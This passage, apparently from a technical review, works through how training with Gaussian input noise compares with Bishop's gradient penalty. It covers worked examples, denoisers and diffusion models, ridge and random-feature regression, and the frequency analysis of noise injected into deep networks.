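Weak noise gives a steep curve. With σ = 0.1, for example, a noisy input of 0.45 lies 4.5σ from the first point and 5.5σ from the second. Noise is very unlikely to move either point that far, but the input is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely to have come from the first as from the second, so the best output is 0.007. At 0.55 the ratio is reversed and the best output is 0.993. Halving σ makes the ratio more extreme, and as σ approaches zero the formula returns the target of the nearest training point.

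At σ = 0.5 the midpoint slope matches the straight line's, but the curve no longer passes through the points. Any smooth curve through both points must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere, so a curve whose slope stays below 1 must miss at least one of them. For two points a distance D apart whose targets differ by J, the midpoint slope is JD/(4σ²), which exceeds the straight line's slope J/D when σ < D/2.

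Suppose the target were a step from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, with unlimited data. The exact filter for noise of σ = 0.1 would blur the step into a ramp of slope 4.0, keeping about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the step's Fourier amplitude at 11 cycles per unit. The two-point solution for the same σ keeps half of the step's amplitude at that frequency.

σ must be comparable to the spacing of the data before smoothing occurs. On a regular grid, when σ is half the spacing, the sum of the Gaussians in the denominator varies by only 1.4% either way, and the exact filter is a good approximation for waves that span many points. When σ is a quarter of the spacing, the sum varies by nearly 60%.

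For the same five-cycle sine wave and σ = 0.01, 100 training points per unit give a spacing equal to σ, and the solution is a sine wave of height 0.952, as the exact filter predicts. With 20 points per unit, the targets repeat 0, 1, 0, −1, and the solution jumps between them with a slope of 125, compared with 31 at the steepest point of the true wave.

Koistinen and Holmstrom fitted one cycle of a sine wave from 40 noisy measurements spread at random over an interval of length 2π, an average spacing of 0.157. They chose the noise level by a cross-validated likelihood, which scores how well a blurred version of the training set predicts points left out of it. The chosen level averaged 0.149. Plain training gave a mean squared distance from the true curve of 0.0218. Adding noise to both the inputs and the targets reduced it to 0.0104, and direct kernel regression at about the same noise level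 reduced it to 0.0045. This target has ω = 1, so noise of 0.149 has a gain of 0.989 and removes about 1% of the wave. The noise was about as wide as the average gap in the data and much narrower than the wave, so it could help without doing much harm. Koistinen and Holmstrom admit that they had picked favourable conditions, and they warn that the size of the noise "cannot be selected blindly".

### An oscillation with zero gradient penalty

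For a finite data set, Bishop's gradient penalty depends on the slope only at the training points, so it does not restrict the function elsewhere.

Suppose the training inputs are the multiples of 1/N and every target is 1. The function cos(2πNx) equals 1 at each input, so its clean loss is zero. Its slope, −2πN sin(2πNx), is also zero at each input, so its gradient penalty is zero. The penalised loss is therefore the same for this function as for the constant 1, even though the cosine falls to −1 between the inputs.

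The exact noisy loss can. With ω = 2πN, the average squared error under noise is

average of (1 − cos(ωn))² = 3/2 − 2g(ω) + ½g(2ω).

For N = 10 and σ = 0.01, g(ω) is 0.821 and g(2ω) is 0.454, so the error is about 0.085 (half that if the loss has a factor of ½), compared with zero for the constant. Adding the (f − t)f″ term that Bishop dropped would not account for this error, because f − t is zero at every training point even though f″ is about −3,900. The effect starts at fourth order in σ, where the term ¾σ⁴(f″)² gives 0.117, a rough estimate of 0.085.

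The penalty correctly describes the effect of weak noise in a narrower situation, where the noise determines which function is learned among those that already fit every point but have different slopes there. Jacobsen and colleagues derive it under this assumption. If f(x_i) = y_i for every i, the (f − t)f″ term is zero for all of these functions, so the factor-of-two error that affected the sine wave doesn't arise. *Noise & Pattern* (Bauer and Müller, 2025) bounds the term for ReLU networks that don't fit perfectly. With a curved output unit such as a sigmoid, the term is at most proportional to the remaining training error.

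For example, every function of the form x + c sin(2πx) passes through our two points. The slope at both points is 1 + 2πc, so the gradient penalty is smallest at c = −1/(2π), where both slopes are zero and the slope at the midpoint is 2. Minimising the exact noisy loss instead gives a midpoint slope of 2.002 at σ = 0.01 and 2.19 at σ = 0.1. The penalty makes the function steeper in the middle than the straight line, because a curve that is flat at both ends has to climb faster in between. With only c to adjust, the midpoint slope stays near 2 at these noise levels, whereas the unrestricted function has a slope of 2,500 at σ = 0.01.

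Bauer and Müller avoid the flattening by adding the same noise to the target. In the two-point example the targets equal the inputs, so a noisy input u would have the target u, and the best function would be f(u) = u, with slope 1 everywhere. In general, their method penalises the Jacobian's difference from the identity matrix instead of the Jacobian itself. To detect defects in manufactured objects, they use it in networks that repair artificially damaged images, and report that it improves both the repairs and the detection. It suits only tasks whose output should reproduce the input. In classification, for example, there is no reason for the noise to appear in the output.

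### What a real network's limited flexibility changes

The two-point example is a small denoiser, a model trained to recover a clean input from a corrupted one, because its targets equal its inputs. Image denoisers are trained the same way, and much of the recent work on the finite-data solution comes from research on them.

For images, σ is far smaller than the spacing of the data. Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023), in *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?*, calculate that the two closest images in the standard benchmark BSD68 are about 97 apart, while a typical noise level is 0.1 per pixel. Only the noise along the line joining the two images affects the choice between them, so 0.1 should be compared with 97/2. An unrestricted function would jump from one image to the other about 235,000 times as steeply as a straight line between them.

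Trained networks don't do this. Zeno and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a direct linear connection from input to output on four points on a line. The network was much smoother than the exact solution, whether it received new noise at every step or reused 9,000 fixed draws per point. (They give σ = 1.5 for this experiment. With points about 3.3 apart, the exact solution at that level has a slope of only about 1.3 in the middle, so the noise was presumably weaker.)

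One reason is that training hardly ever samples the region where the two solutions differ. In our example with σ = 0.1, only about one draw in 3.5 million moves the point at 0 past the midpoint. Zeno and colleagues show that reaching the exact solution takes exponentially many draws when the noise is weak. They also considered whether their networks were too small to represent it, but in that case the test error should have risen as the networks grew, and it didn't.

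The other reason is weight decay, a small penalty on the squared weights. For a network of this kind with one input, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on ∫|f″(x)| dx, the total amount by which the slope changes. Zeno and colleagues prove that, among all functions that return the clean value for every noisy training input, the one with the smallest penalty is flat across the range of noise seen around each point and straight between those ranges.

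If the noise samples in our example reach 4σ from each training point, the network's function is flat up to 0.4, rises with slope 5, and is flat again from 0.6. Its average squared error under the noise is less than one millionth. The exact solution has a slightly lower error, but its slope rises to 25 and falls back to zero, a total change of 50 compared with 10 for the network. At the weight-decay strength of 10⁻⁵ that Zeno and colleagues used, the steeper curve would add 4 × 10⁻⁴ to the loss while reducing the error by less than 10⁻⁶. Weaker noise makes the network's function less steep, whereas it makes the exact solution steeper. At σ = 0.01 the network's slope is 1.09, and it tends to 1 as the noise disappears.

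This helps generalisation if real data fall between the training points. Suppose clean values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the noise is almost zero. The exact solution moves every input to 0 or 1, with a mean squared error of 1/12, while the network leaves each input nearly unchanged. Zeno and colleagues prove that for data on a line, the network's function has the lower error whenever the noise is weak enough and the data's density is positive everywhere between the outermost training points. How weak the noise must be depends on how much of the data lies in the gaps between training points.

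Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, found the same shape in a different way. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise with a learned denoiser, starting from pure noise. If the denoiser is the exact solution, the process ends at one of the training images, so a model that produces anything new must have learned something else. Chen took two training points, at −1 and 1, and looked for the function with the least total change of slope among those close to the exact solution. The function that is flat near the points and straight between them comes within a factor of two of this minimum, and the width of its flat parts is proportional to σ. Networks trained with weight decay learned nearly this function, and using it for generation produced points throughout the segment between the two training points. Chen also trained networks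 without weight decay on points around a circle, and these generated points along the nearly straight lines between neighbours, so weight decay isn't essential.

One can also smooth the exact solution deliberately. Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, use no network and average the kernel-regression formula over small random shifts of its input. Near the boundary between two training points, some shifts land on one side and some on the other, so the average points to a place between them, and the resulting samples are averages of several training points. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that 128 of 1,000 samples from a standard model were suspiciously close to a single training image, and that three versions of its smoothing reduced this to between 4 and 11.

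Convolutional networks are limited in a different way, because each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input and the same rule applies at every position. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, derive the best function under these two restrictions. It is still kernel regression, but it compares patches instead of whole images, and each output pixel is a weighted average of the central pixels of similar training patches. The formula matched trained networks on several tasks and data sets with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least about 25 decibels, a typical error of under 6% of the brightness range. A thousand images of 32 by 32 pixels contain about a million patches, and small patches lie much closer together than whole images do, so the noise is more likely to be comparable to the distances between them.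 For very weak noise the formula again becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the centre of the best-matching patch.

### Data on a curved surface

Kernel regression measures straight-line distance in the input space. If the data lie on a curved surface, this distance can be a poor measure of similarity, and isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, moves inputs off the surface.

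On a flat surface this movement doesn't affect the exact solution. The squared distance from u to a training point is the squared distance along the surface plus the squared distance off it. The second part is the same for every training point, so it cancels from the formula, but on a curved surface it doesn't. In a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, two neighbouring turns are close together in space but far apart along the sheet, and may have quite different targets. Noise strong enough to bridge the gaps between training points along the sheet can also reach the next turn, and the best output then mixes unrelated targets.

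Jacobsen and colleagues compared isotropic noise with three alternatives on six surfaces in three dimensions, each with a known formula: a sphere, two distorted spheres, two ring shapes and a Swiss roll. Tangent noise keeps only the part of the random vector that lies in the plane touching the surface. Geodesic noise carries that part along the shortest path on the surface, and Brownian noise takes many small random steps on it. The networks had three layers of 64 units and trained on 200 points, or 40 for one of the distorted spheres. The baseline was the same network without noise. Each result is the average of five runs at that method's best noise level.

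On the Swiss roll, isotropic noise left the test error unchanged, at 1.00 times the baseline. Tangent noise reduced it to 0.62, geodesic noise to 0.47 and Brownian noise to 0.46, each with a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07. On the other five surfaces, no method clearly beat the baseline. The largest gain was 9%, from isotropic noise on the ordinary sphere, where the baseline's standard error was 16%. On the thin ring, every kind of noise did worse than none, though the differences were within the uncertainty. Jacobsen and colleagues report each method at its best noise level, and the baseline has no noise level to tune, so small gains could also come from choosing the best of several tries.

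The Swiss roll result is large enough to take seriously, and geodesic and Brownian noise were also less sensitive to the choice of noise level. Jacobsen and colleagues expect bigger advantages in high dimensions, where a random vector is almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. They haven't tested this, and the argument is incomplete because isotropic noise still has standard deviation σ in each direction along the surface, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. The harm from isotropic noise should depend on how strongly the surface bends over the distance the noise moves an input. Their methods also require knowing the shape of the surface, which is rarely possible for real data.

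## Linear and random-feature models: when damping lowers the test error

With weak noise and few training points, the best unrestricted function jumps from one target to the next. A linear model can't do that because its slope is the same everywhere. Noise that penalises the slope at the training points therefore penalises it everywhere. For a linear model, the effect of the noise has an exact formula at any noise level and for any data set, so we can work out whether the damping improves the predictions.

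### Linear regression with noisy inputs

Let the model be f(x) = w·x, with one weight per input, and let there be m training pairs. Adding the noise vector n to an input changes the error from w·x_i − y_i to w·x_i − y_i + w·n. When we square this and average over the noise, the cross term vanishes and (w·n)² averages to σ²|w|². The noisy loss, summed over the training set, is therefore

Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)² + mσ²|w|².

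This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Bishop's gradient penalty is exact here because the second derivative of a linear function is zero, so the term he dropped is also zero. For the single training pair x = 2 and y = 1 from the first section, noise of σ = 0.1 moves the best weight from 0.5 to 2/(4 + 0.01) ≈ 0.499.

To see where the shrinking is strongest, describe the inputs by their principal directions. These are perpendicular directions, chosen so that the data's coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Let λ be the variance of the data along one of them (this λ is not the penalty weight in Bishop's E + λΩ). If the inputs average to zero, the least-squares weight along that direction is the covariance between coordinate and target, divided by λ. Input noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but raises the variance of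 the coordinate to λ + σ². The new weight is therefore the old one multiplied by

λ/(λ + σ²).

With σ = 0.1, a direction of variance 4 keeps 99.8% of its weight and a direction of variance 0.01 keeps half.

The list of variances is often called a spectrum, and Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, accordingly describe the effect of noise and similar methods as spectral regularisation. That spectrum belongs to the data. It is not the Fourier spectrum of the learned function, and a linear function has no oscillation to damp. The two formulas do look alike, since λ/(λ + σ²) becomes the gradient penalty's gain 1/(1 + σ²ω²) if we write 1/λ for ω². In both, σ competes with a length. For the linear model the length is √λ, the spread of the data, and for a wave it is 1/ω, about a sixth of a wavelength. (In photographs the directions of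 low variance are mostly fine patterns, so noise on a linear model's pixels mainly reduces its use of high spatial frequencies.)

Other random changes to the inputs shrink the weights differently. Lin and colleagues show that any change that leaves the inputs the same on average adds the penalty m wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the change, averaged over the training set. For Gaussian noise, C is σ²I. Another common method sets each input to zero with probability β and scales up the rest to compensate. Its penalty on each weight is proportional to the variance of that input, so if the inputs are uncorrelated, every weight shrinks by the same factor 1 − β. Gaussian noise shrinks the weights most in the directions where the data vary least, because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

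If there are more input dimensions than training points, many linear functions fit the data perfectly. As σ approaches zero, training with Gaussian noise gives the one with the smallest |w|, which is the least steep. Weak noise had the opposite effect on the unrestricted function in the previous section.

Ridge regression is only a rough guide to deep networks. In *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024) fine-tuned image models with ten kinds of augmentation, three of them Gaussian noise of different strengths. They compared the eigenvalues of the resulting weight matrices with those from other methods. Augmentation's effect on the weights was more like that of dropout, which disables random units during training, than that of weight decay, the deep-learning version of the ridge penalty. The comparison pools the kinds of augmentation, so it doesn't isolate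 the effect of noise.

### Random cosine features

A random-feature model can oscillate and still be as easy to solve as linear regression. It passes x through a fixed set of randomly chosen functions and trains only the weights that combine them. With cosines the model is

f(x) = Σ_k a_k φ_k(x), where φ_k(x) = √2 cos(ω_k x + b_k).

The frequencies ω_k and phases b_k stay fixed, and the factor √2 gives each feature a mean square of 1. We again take x to lie on the circle of circumference 1, with evenly spread inputs, and assume that each feature completes a different whole number of cycles around it.

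Averaged over the noise on x, the feature φ_k(x) becomes g(ω_k)φ_k(x), by the calculation that gave the exact filter, but individual noisy values fluctuate around that average. Randomly shifting evenly spread inputs doesn't change the feature's average square, which stays at 1. The noise-averaged feature accounts for g(ω_k)² of this, and the remaining 1 − g(ω_k)² is variance from the noise.

Now suppose that the target contains this feature with coefficient c. The part of the loss that depends on the model's coefficient a is

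(ga − c)² + (1 − g²)a² = a² − 2gca + c²,

which is smallest at a = gc, as for the exact filter. The mean on its own would give c/g, the sharpening that comes from averaging the predictions before taking the loss, and the variance penalty turns it into damping.

An ordinary ridge penalty on the weights a_k shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, whatever its frequency. Input noise instead penalises each feature according to its sensitivity to x, by about σ²ω² when the noise is small. Input noise is therefore equivalent to a ridge penalty on the weights only when the features are linear in the inputs.

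Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, write the loss this way for any fixed features and almost any random change to the data. When the change doesn't affect the target, the loss is the squared error of a model built on the averaged features, plus a penalty whose matrix is the covariance of the features under the change. For the cosines, that matrix is diagonal with entries 1 − g².

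The calculation can hold exactly for a finite training set. With 100 evenly spaced points and features of at most 20 cycles, the product of any two features contains waves of at most 40 cycles, which average to zero over the points just as they do over the whole circle. The noisy solution is therefore gc at every noise level, even when the noise is much smaller than the spacing between points. This model can't produce the jumps described in the previous section because it has no high-frequency features.

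### When a smaller coefficient is a better one

Suppose now that the targets contain measurement errors, so that the data give an imperfect estimate of the coefficient, equal to c plus a random error with mean zero and variance τ². With m evenly spaced points and measurement errors of variance s² in the targets, τ² is s²/m. Input noise multiplies the whole estimate by g, both the signal and the error. The expected squared difference from the true coefficient becomes

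(1 − g)²c² + g²τ².

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the signal that the damping removes, and the second is the variance that remains. Without input noise, the total is τ².

Let τ² = 0.25 and σ = 0.01. A five-cycle component with c = 1 has gain 0.952, and its error falls from 0.25 to 0.229. A 25-cycle component with c = 1 has gain 0.291, and its error rises to 0.524, almost all of it from lost signal. If the 25-cycle component has c = 0.1, the same gain lowers the error to 0.026, about a tenth of its original value. The last two cases differ only in the size of the true coefficient, c.

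Noise helps, then, when the components it damps are mostly estimation error. More exactly, a gain g lowers the error if

c²/τ² < (1 + g)/(1 − g).

The right-hand side is about 41 for g = 0.952 and 1.8 for g = 0.291. When c = 1, c²/τ² is 4. The best gain for a single component is c²/(c² + τ²), which is 0.8 for c = 1 and 0.04 for c = 0.1.

Input noise can't give each component its best gain, because a single parameter σ sets all the gains. One example is a model with 20 features, √2 sin(2πrx) for r from 1 to 20, and a target whose coefficients are 1/r. The model is fitted to 100 evenly spaced points whose measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1, so each estimated coefficient has error variance τ² = 0.01. The table gives the total error, measured against the true function.

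| Noise level σ | Lost signal | Remaining estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0071 | 0.1264 | 0.1335 |
| 0.02 | 0.0439 | 0.0655 | 0.1094 |
| 0.03 | 0.0896 | 0.0420 | 0.1316 |
| 0.05 | 0.1819 | 0.0232 | 0.2051 |

The best of these noise levels nearly halves the error, while σ = 0.05 is slightly worse than no noise. Choosing the best gain separately for every component would give an error of 0.107, so a single well-chosen σ comes very close. This is because the target's coefficients fall steadily with frequency while the estimation error is the same for all of them, so the high-frequency components are the least reliable. The ideal gains for this target are 1/(1 + 0.01r²), which is the gain of the gradient penalty with σ ≈ 0.016.

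If all the signal is in the 20-cycle component, with a coefficient of 1, the same noise (σ = 0.02) raises the error from 0.20 to 0.98. Much weaker noise still lowers the error slightly (to 0.199 at σ = 0.001), because to first order in σ² the noise reduces the variance but adds no bias. That benefit depends on starting from an unbiased estimate. If the model has already shrunk the coefficient below its best value, any further damping increases the error.

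Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, prove a related identity for models that estimate each coefficient by averaging the target times the feature. If the same set of transformations is applied to every data point, fitting the augmented data gives the same function as fitting the original data and then averaging that function over the transformations. They focus on exact symmetries such as rotations and permutations, but the identity also applies to shifts around our circle, which are symmetries too. We saw earlier that, for a perfect fit, blurring after training matches training with noise. With many shifts drawn from a Gaussian, the identity extends this result to fits that contain estimation errors.

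### Models with more weights than data

In the example, every coefficient had the same estimation error, and the model had far fewer weights than data points. Modern models often have more weights than data points. Lin and colleagues study this case for linear regression, assuming the target is a linear function of the inputs plus random error and the inputs have no extreme outliers. They derive upper bounds on the test error, which are tight up to constant factors under some further conditions.

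Their bounds for Gaussian noise match the known bounds for ridge regression with a penalty of strength mσ². In these bounds, mσ² is always added to the total variance of the data's weaker directions. For example, suppose that 100 training points have a few strong directions and 10,000 weak ones, each with variance 0.01. The weak directions' variances add up to 100, the same as mσ² for noise with σ = 1. The weak directions therefore already affect the strong ones roughly as strong added noise would, shrinking the unregularised solution. Extra noise may then remove too much signal. A negative ridge penalty would undo some of the shrinking, and earlier studies had found one useful in some problems of this kind, but Lin and colleagues point out that augmentation can't produce one.

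In their simulations, the test error in regression depended strongly on σ, which they varied from 0 to 1.8, while classification was much less sensitive. The difference is easy to explain when the data have unit variance in every direction. With plenty of data, noise of σ = 1.8 then multiplies every weight by 1/(1 + 3.24) ≈ 0.24. A regression model predicts about a quarter of the right value, but a classifier that uses only the sign of its output makes the same decisions as before. If the variances differ, the noise also changes the relative sizes of the weights, which can change the decisions.

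Damping can lower the test error a lot when the number of weights is close to the number of training points. Without regularisation, the test error typically peaks there and falls again as the model grows, which is called double descent. At the peak, the model has just enough freedom to fit every measurement error, but only with very large weights. In the terms used above, τ² is very large. Lin and colleagues found no such peak when they computed the exact average over the random changes to the inputs. When they instead made a few altered copies of each training point in advance, the peak moved. With 128 input variables and k copies, it appeared at about 128/k original points, and it almost disappeared once k exceeded 8.

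Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, found the same rule for random-feature models. When they made ℓ noisy copies of each input before training, the peak in test error moved from one feature per training point to ℓ features per training point. The copies lowered the test error for models with fewer than ℓ features per point. In both studies the peak lies where the number of trained weights equals the total number of noisy copies, so a fixed set of copies behaves like a larger data set. With fresh noise at every step, there is no fixed number of copies and no peak.

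Dhifallah and Lu also calculated the limit of many noisy copies. The model's features are h(f·x), where f is a fixed random vector and h is an activation function such as a ReLU. In this limit, training on noisy copies gives the same training and test errors as training on clean inputs with a different activation function and an additional weighted ridge penalty. The new function must match three averages involving h under noise, and h averaged over the noise matches all three. The penalty matrix is the average covariance of the features under noise. The averaged function and the penalty matrix extend the mean and variance from the cosine calculation to a general activation function.

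The result rests on strong assumptions. The inputs and the noise are Gaussian, and the numbers of inputs, features and training points all grow in fixed proportion. Dhifallah and Lu also rely on a conjecture, which they tested in simulations but did not prove, that each nonlinear feature can be replaced by a linear function of the input and the noise plus independent Gaussian terms of the right size. This treats the nonlinear part of each feature as random error, so the formulas describe how well the model learns a linear trend in the inputs, but not how well it learns individual frequencies of a wavy target.

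Within those limits the predictions were accurate. They agreed closely with simulations that used 400 to 1,500 inputs, and with roughly 70 to 180 copies per point the simulated error was already at its limit. The test error had a single minimum as a function of the noise level, as in the table above. (The paper calls its noise parameter a variance, but it multiplies a standard Gaussian vector, so it is the standard deviation σ.)

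Noise did not always remove the double descent. In a regression problem with σ = 0.4, the error fell steadily as features were added for step and ReLU activations, but not for SoftPlus, a smoothed ReLU. The penalty formula may explain this. One part of the penalty comes from the activation's linear response to the noise and is the same for ReLU and SoftPlus, while the other comes from the curvature and acts as an equal ridge on every feature. At σ = 0.4, the strength of this ridge is about 0.06 for the step, 0.03 for the ReLU and 0.007 for SoftPlus. The SoftPlus value is less than the ridge of 0.01 that Dhifallah and Lu had already included. It is small because SoftPlus is nearly straight over the range of the inputs. In a classification problem with SoftPlus, the error did fall steadily with noise of σ = 4, four times the spread of the inputs.

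Morisset and colleagues do not assume Gaussian inputs or a model that contains the right features. They do require the fixed features to change smoothly with the input and the number of features to grow no faster than the number of samples, and they include a small ridge penalty. Their formula predicts the test error from averages over the true distribution. When the model has the right features and the noise doesn't change their means, the formula generalises the rule for a single coefficient. Augmentation helps if it makes the features vary a lot in directions that carry no signal, and hurts if it makes them vary a lot in directions that carry much of the signal. For cosine features, input noise creates the most variation at high frequencies, so it suits targets with little signal there.

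Their most interesting result is for models with the wrong features. They generated targets with one random network and fitted them using features from another, so that even unlimited data would leave an error. Replacing randomly chosen inputs with noise reduced the variance, and the bias barely increased until the replacement became unrealistically strong. They suggest that the bias from the wrong features was so large that the extra bias hardly mattered. This is consistent with the trade-off in the table, but it means that the bias added by damping may matter less for a poor model than for a good one.

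The evidence that the formula is accurate is mostly empirical. The proven bound on its error contains the ridge strength to the power −9/2, which is more than 700,000 at the paper's setting of 0.05, and this factor is divided only by the square root of the number of training points. The formula still matched the simulations closely, though less so as the ridge shrank.

Morisset and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise on MNIST digits, predicting the central 5 × 5 pixels from the other 759. The pixels ranged from 0 to 1, and the noise had σ = 0.25. With few training images, adding noise gave a lower test error than a ridge penalty of 0.001 alone, mainly by reducing the variance. In the version where the features were the pixels themselves, the noise is equivalent to a stronger ridge penalty. At the largest weight they gave the noisy loss, 0.75, it adds 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.047 to the penalty,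 47 times its original strength. A ridge penalty of 0.048 without noise would have produced the same model, so the improvement in that version shows that 0.001 was too weak a penalty for so few images.

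## Noise in every layer of a deep network: the Sobolev analysis and its tests

Unlike a random-feature model, which trains only its last layer, a deep network trains every layer, and noise can enter at any of them. Camuto and colleagues studied networks with fresh Gaussian noise added to the input and to the activations of every hidden layer, but not to the output. They derived the penalty this noise adds to the loss, rewrote it as an integral over the function's frequencies, and compared networks trained with the penalty to networks trained with the noise. Input noise alone is the special case with no noise in the hidden layers.

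### A network with one hidden unit

The smallest network with a hidden layer is f(x) = vφ(wx), where w and v are weights and φ is the activation function. If we add n₀ to the input and n₁ to the hidden activation, the output becomes

v[φ(w(x + n₀)) + n₁].

Expanding φ to second order in n₀ gives

f + a n₀ + v n₁ + ½vw²φ″(wx) n₀², where a = vwφ′(wx).

Here a is the slope of the output with respect to the input, and v is its slope with respect to the hidden activation. Now subtract the target y, square, and average over both noises. They are independent and have mean zero, so their cross product disappears. To order σ², half the squared error becomes

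½(f − y)² + ½σ₀²a² + ½σ₁²v² + ½σ₀²(f − y)vw²φ″(wx).

With σ₁ = 0, this is the expansion behind Bishop's result for input noise alone. The hidden noise adds one term, ½σ₁²v², and no curvature term, because the output is linear in the hidden activation.

The input-noise penalty depends only on the function the network computes, but the hidden-noise penalty also depends on how the scale is split between w and v. Suppose φ is a ReLU, x is positive, and both noise variances are 0.1. With w = 0.5 and v = 2, the network computes f(x) = x, and the penalty is 0.05 from the input noise plus 0.2 from the hidden noise. With w = 2 and v = 0.5, the function and the input term are the same, but the hidden term falls to 0.0125. If w grows further and v shrinks to match, the hidden term tends to zero while the function stays the same.

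This loophole exists only for additive noise. Camuto and colleagues also study multiplicative noise, whose standard deviation at each unit is proportional to the unit's activation. In this example its penalty is ½σ₁²f², which is the same for both pairs of weights. Weight decay would also close the loophole, since it penalises a large w.

### The penalty for any number of layers

Let h_k be the activations of layer k, with h_0 = x, and let J_k be the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to h_k. For squared error, the general penalty is

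R = ½ Σ_k σ_k² ‖J_k(x)‖², averaged over the data,

where ‖J_k‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the sum runs from the input to the last hidden layer. Each J_k describes everything between layer k and the output, not just the next layer. In the small network above, J_0 is a and J_1 is v.

For other losses the penalty is ½ Σ_k σ_k² Tr(J_kᵀ H J_k), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. H gives more weight to output changes to which the loss is more sensitive. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the outputs are scores that softmax turns into probabilities p_i, so H has diagonal entries p_i(1 − p_i) and off-diagonal entries −p_i p_j. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label and is never negative.

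With two classes the trace equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the difference between the two rows of J_k, which matches the earlier result for a single score. To reduce computation and link the penalty to frequencies, Camuto and colleagues keep only the diagonal of H, which can change the penalty a lot. When p = ½, for example, noise that raises both scores equally leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the true penalty is zero, but the diagonal version is positive. If the noise instead raises one score and lowers the other equally, the diagonal version is half the true value. Camuto and colleagues justify the simplification with heat maps from small trained networks, in which the off-diagonal products were mostly negligible. They were less negligible for the input layer, the one that matters for input noise.

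The theorem also contains a remainder, which the proof defines as everything the noise adds to the loss beyond R. The equation therefore holds by construction, and it is useful only if the remainder is small. Part of the remainder comes from higher powers of the noise and interactions between the noise in different layers, and shrinks quickly as σ falls. The rest is the curvature term from the small network, (f − y) times a second derivative of f, which is of order σ² like R, so weaker noise doesn't make it smaller relative to R.

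Camuto, in *Explicit Regularisation in GNIs*, a plain summary of the paper, explains the choice of R by its constant sign. Bishop had likewise objected that the curvature term can have either sign, but that doesn't make the term negligible. Two more recent papers handle the term more explicitly. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) reduces the effect of its noise to a pure Jacobian penalty only if the model is locally linear in the noisy directions or the gradient of the loss is close to zero. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which adds noise to a learned representation, keeps the term on purpose. It uses the smooth GELU activation because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. (As we saw earlier, the kinks of a ReLU network still contribute to the average.)

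R depends on the noise only through its variance, so any zero-mean noise that is independent across units and has the same variance gives the same R. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) argues from information theory that Gaussian noise on the activations should regularise most strongly. If that is right, Gaussian noise's advantage must come from the remainder or from the randomness of training.

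### The penalty as an integral over frequencies

The Sobolev part of the analysis starts from the data-weighted squared slope, ∫ f′(x)² p(x) dx, where p is the density of the data. For one input and one output, the paper's second theorem states that

∫ f′(x)² p(x) dx = ∫ | G(ω) · (G ∗ P)(ω)* | dω, where G(ω) = ω f̂(ω).

P is the Fourier transform of p, and the raised star marks a complex conjugate. The convolution G ∗ P replaces G at each frequency with a weighted average of G at nearby frequencies. If the data are spread evenly over a very long interval, P is a narrow spike, the convolution leaves G unchanged, and the integrand is ω²|f̂(ω)|². If the data fill an interval of length ℓ, P is roughly one cycle per ℓ wide, and frequency components closer together than that mix.

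The absolute value inside the integral is a mistake. It first appears in the proof around f′(x)²p(x), where it changes nothing because that quantity is never negative, but the proof then keeps it in the frequency integral, where the contributions can be negative. Plancherel's theorem gives the integral without the absolute value (up to a constant that depends on the definition of the transform), so the stated formula is in general an upper bound, not an equality.

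We can check this on the circle of circumference 1, with slope f′(x) = cos(2πx) + b cos(6πx) and density p(x) = 1 − cos(4πx). Integrating p(x) f′(x)² directly gives ¼ − b/2 + b²/2. In the frequency sum, the one-cycle component, cos(2πx), contributes ¼ − b/4, and the three-cycle component, b cos(6πx), contributes b²/2 − b/4. With b = ¼, these contributions are 0.188 and −0.031, which add up to the correct 0.156. Adding their absolute values instead gives 0.219, which is 40% too high.

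The negative contribution is large enough that adding the ripple, a faster component, lowers the penalty from 0.25 (at b = 0) to 0.156. The ripple flattens the function where the data are dense and steepens it where they are sparse. If the data were evenly spread, the same ripple would raise the penalty from 0.5 to 0.531. The factor of ω in G generally increases the penalty on fast components, as Camuto and colleagues say, but with uneven data the penalty doesn't rank functions by frequency alone.

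The proof also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. It bounds the integral of f′²p² by the integral of f′²p, which is false for a concentrated density. If f′ = 1 and p is 10 on an interval of length 0.1, the first integral is 10 and the second is 1. Assuming a bounded density repairs the argument. A reviewer of Camuto and colleagues' NeurIPS submission had questioned the use of Plancherel's theorem on a limited region. The published version integrates over the whole space and lets the density be zero outside the region. The growth of a ReLU network far from the data then doesn't matter, because changing f there leaves the left-hand side unchanged.

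But a real data set has no bounded density. The paper treats the data as infinitely narrow spikes at the training points and says that the formula becomes exact as the batch grows to the whole data set. The left-hand side does become the average of f′(x_i)² over the points, but on the right-hand side P no longer fades at high frequencies. For ten evenly spaced points, P is equally strong at 0, 10, 20 and all further multiples of ten cycles, so the convolution adds together components that are far apart. Those components can cancel, which is why the gradient penalty was zero for cos(2πNx) earlier. We therefore cannot conclude anything about frequencies without another reason to think the network does not oscillate between the points.

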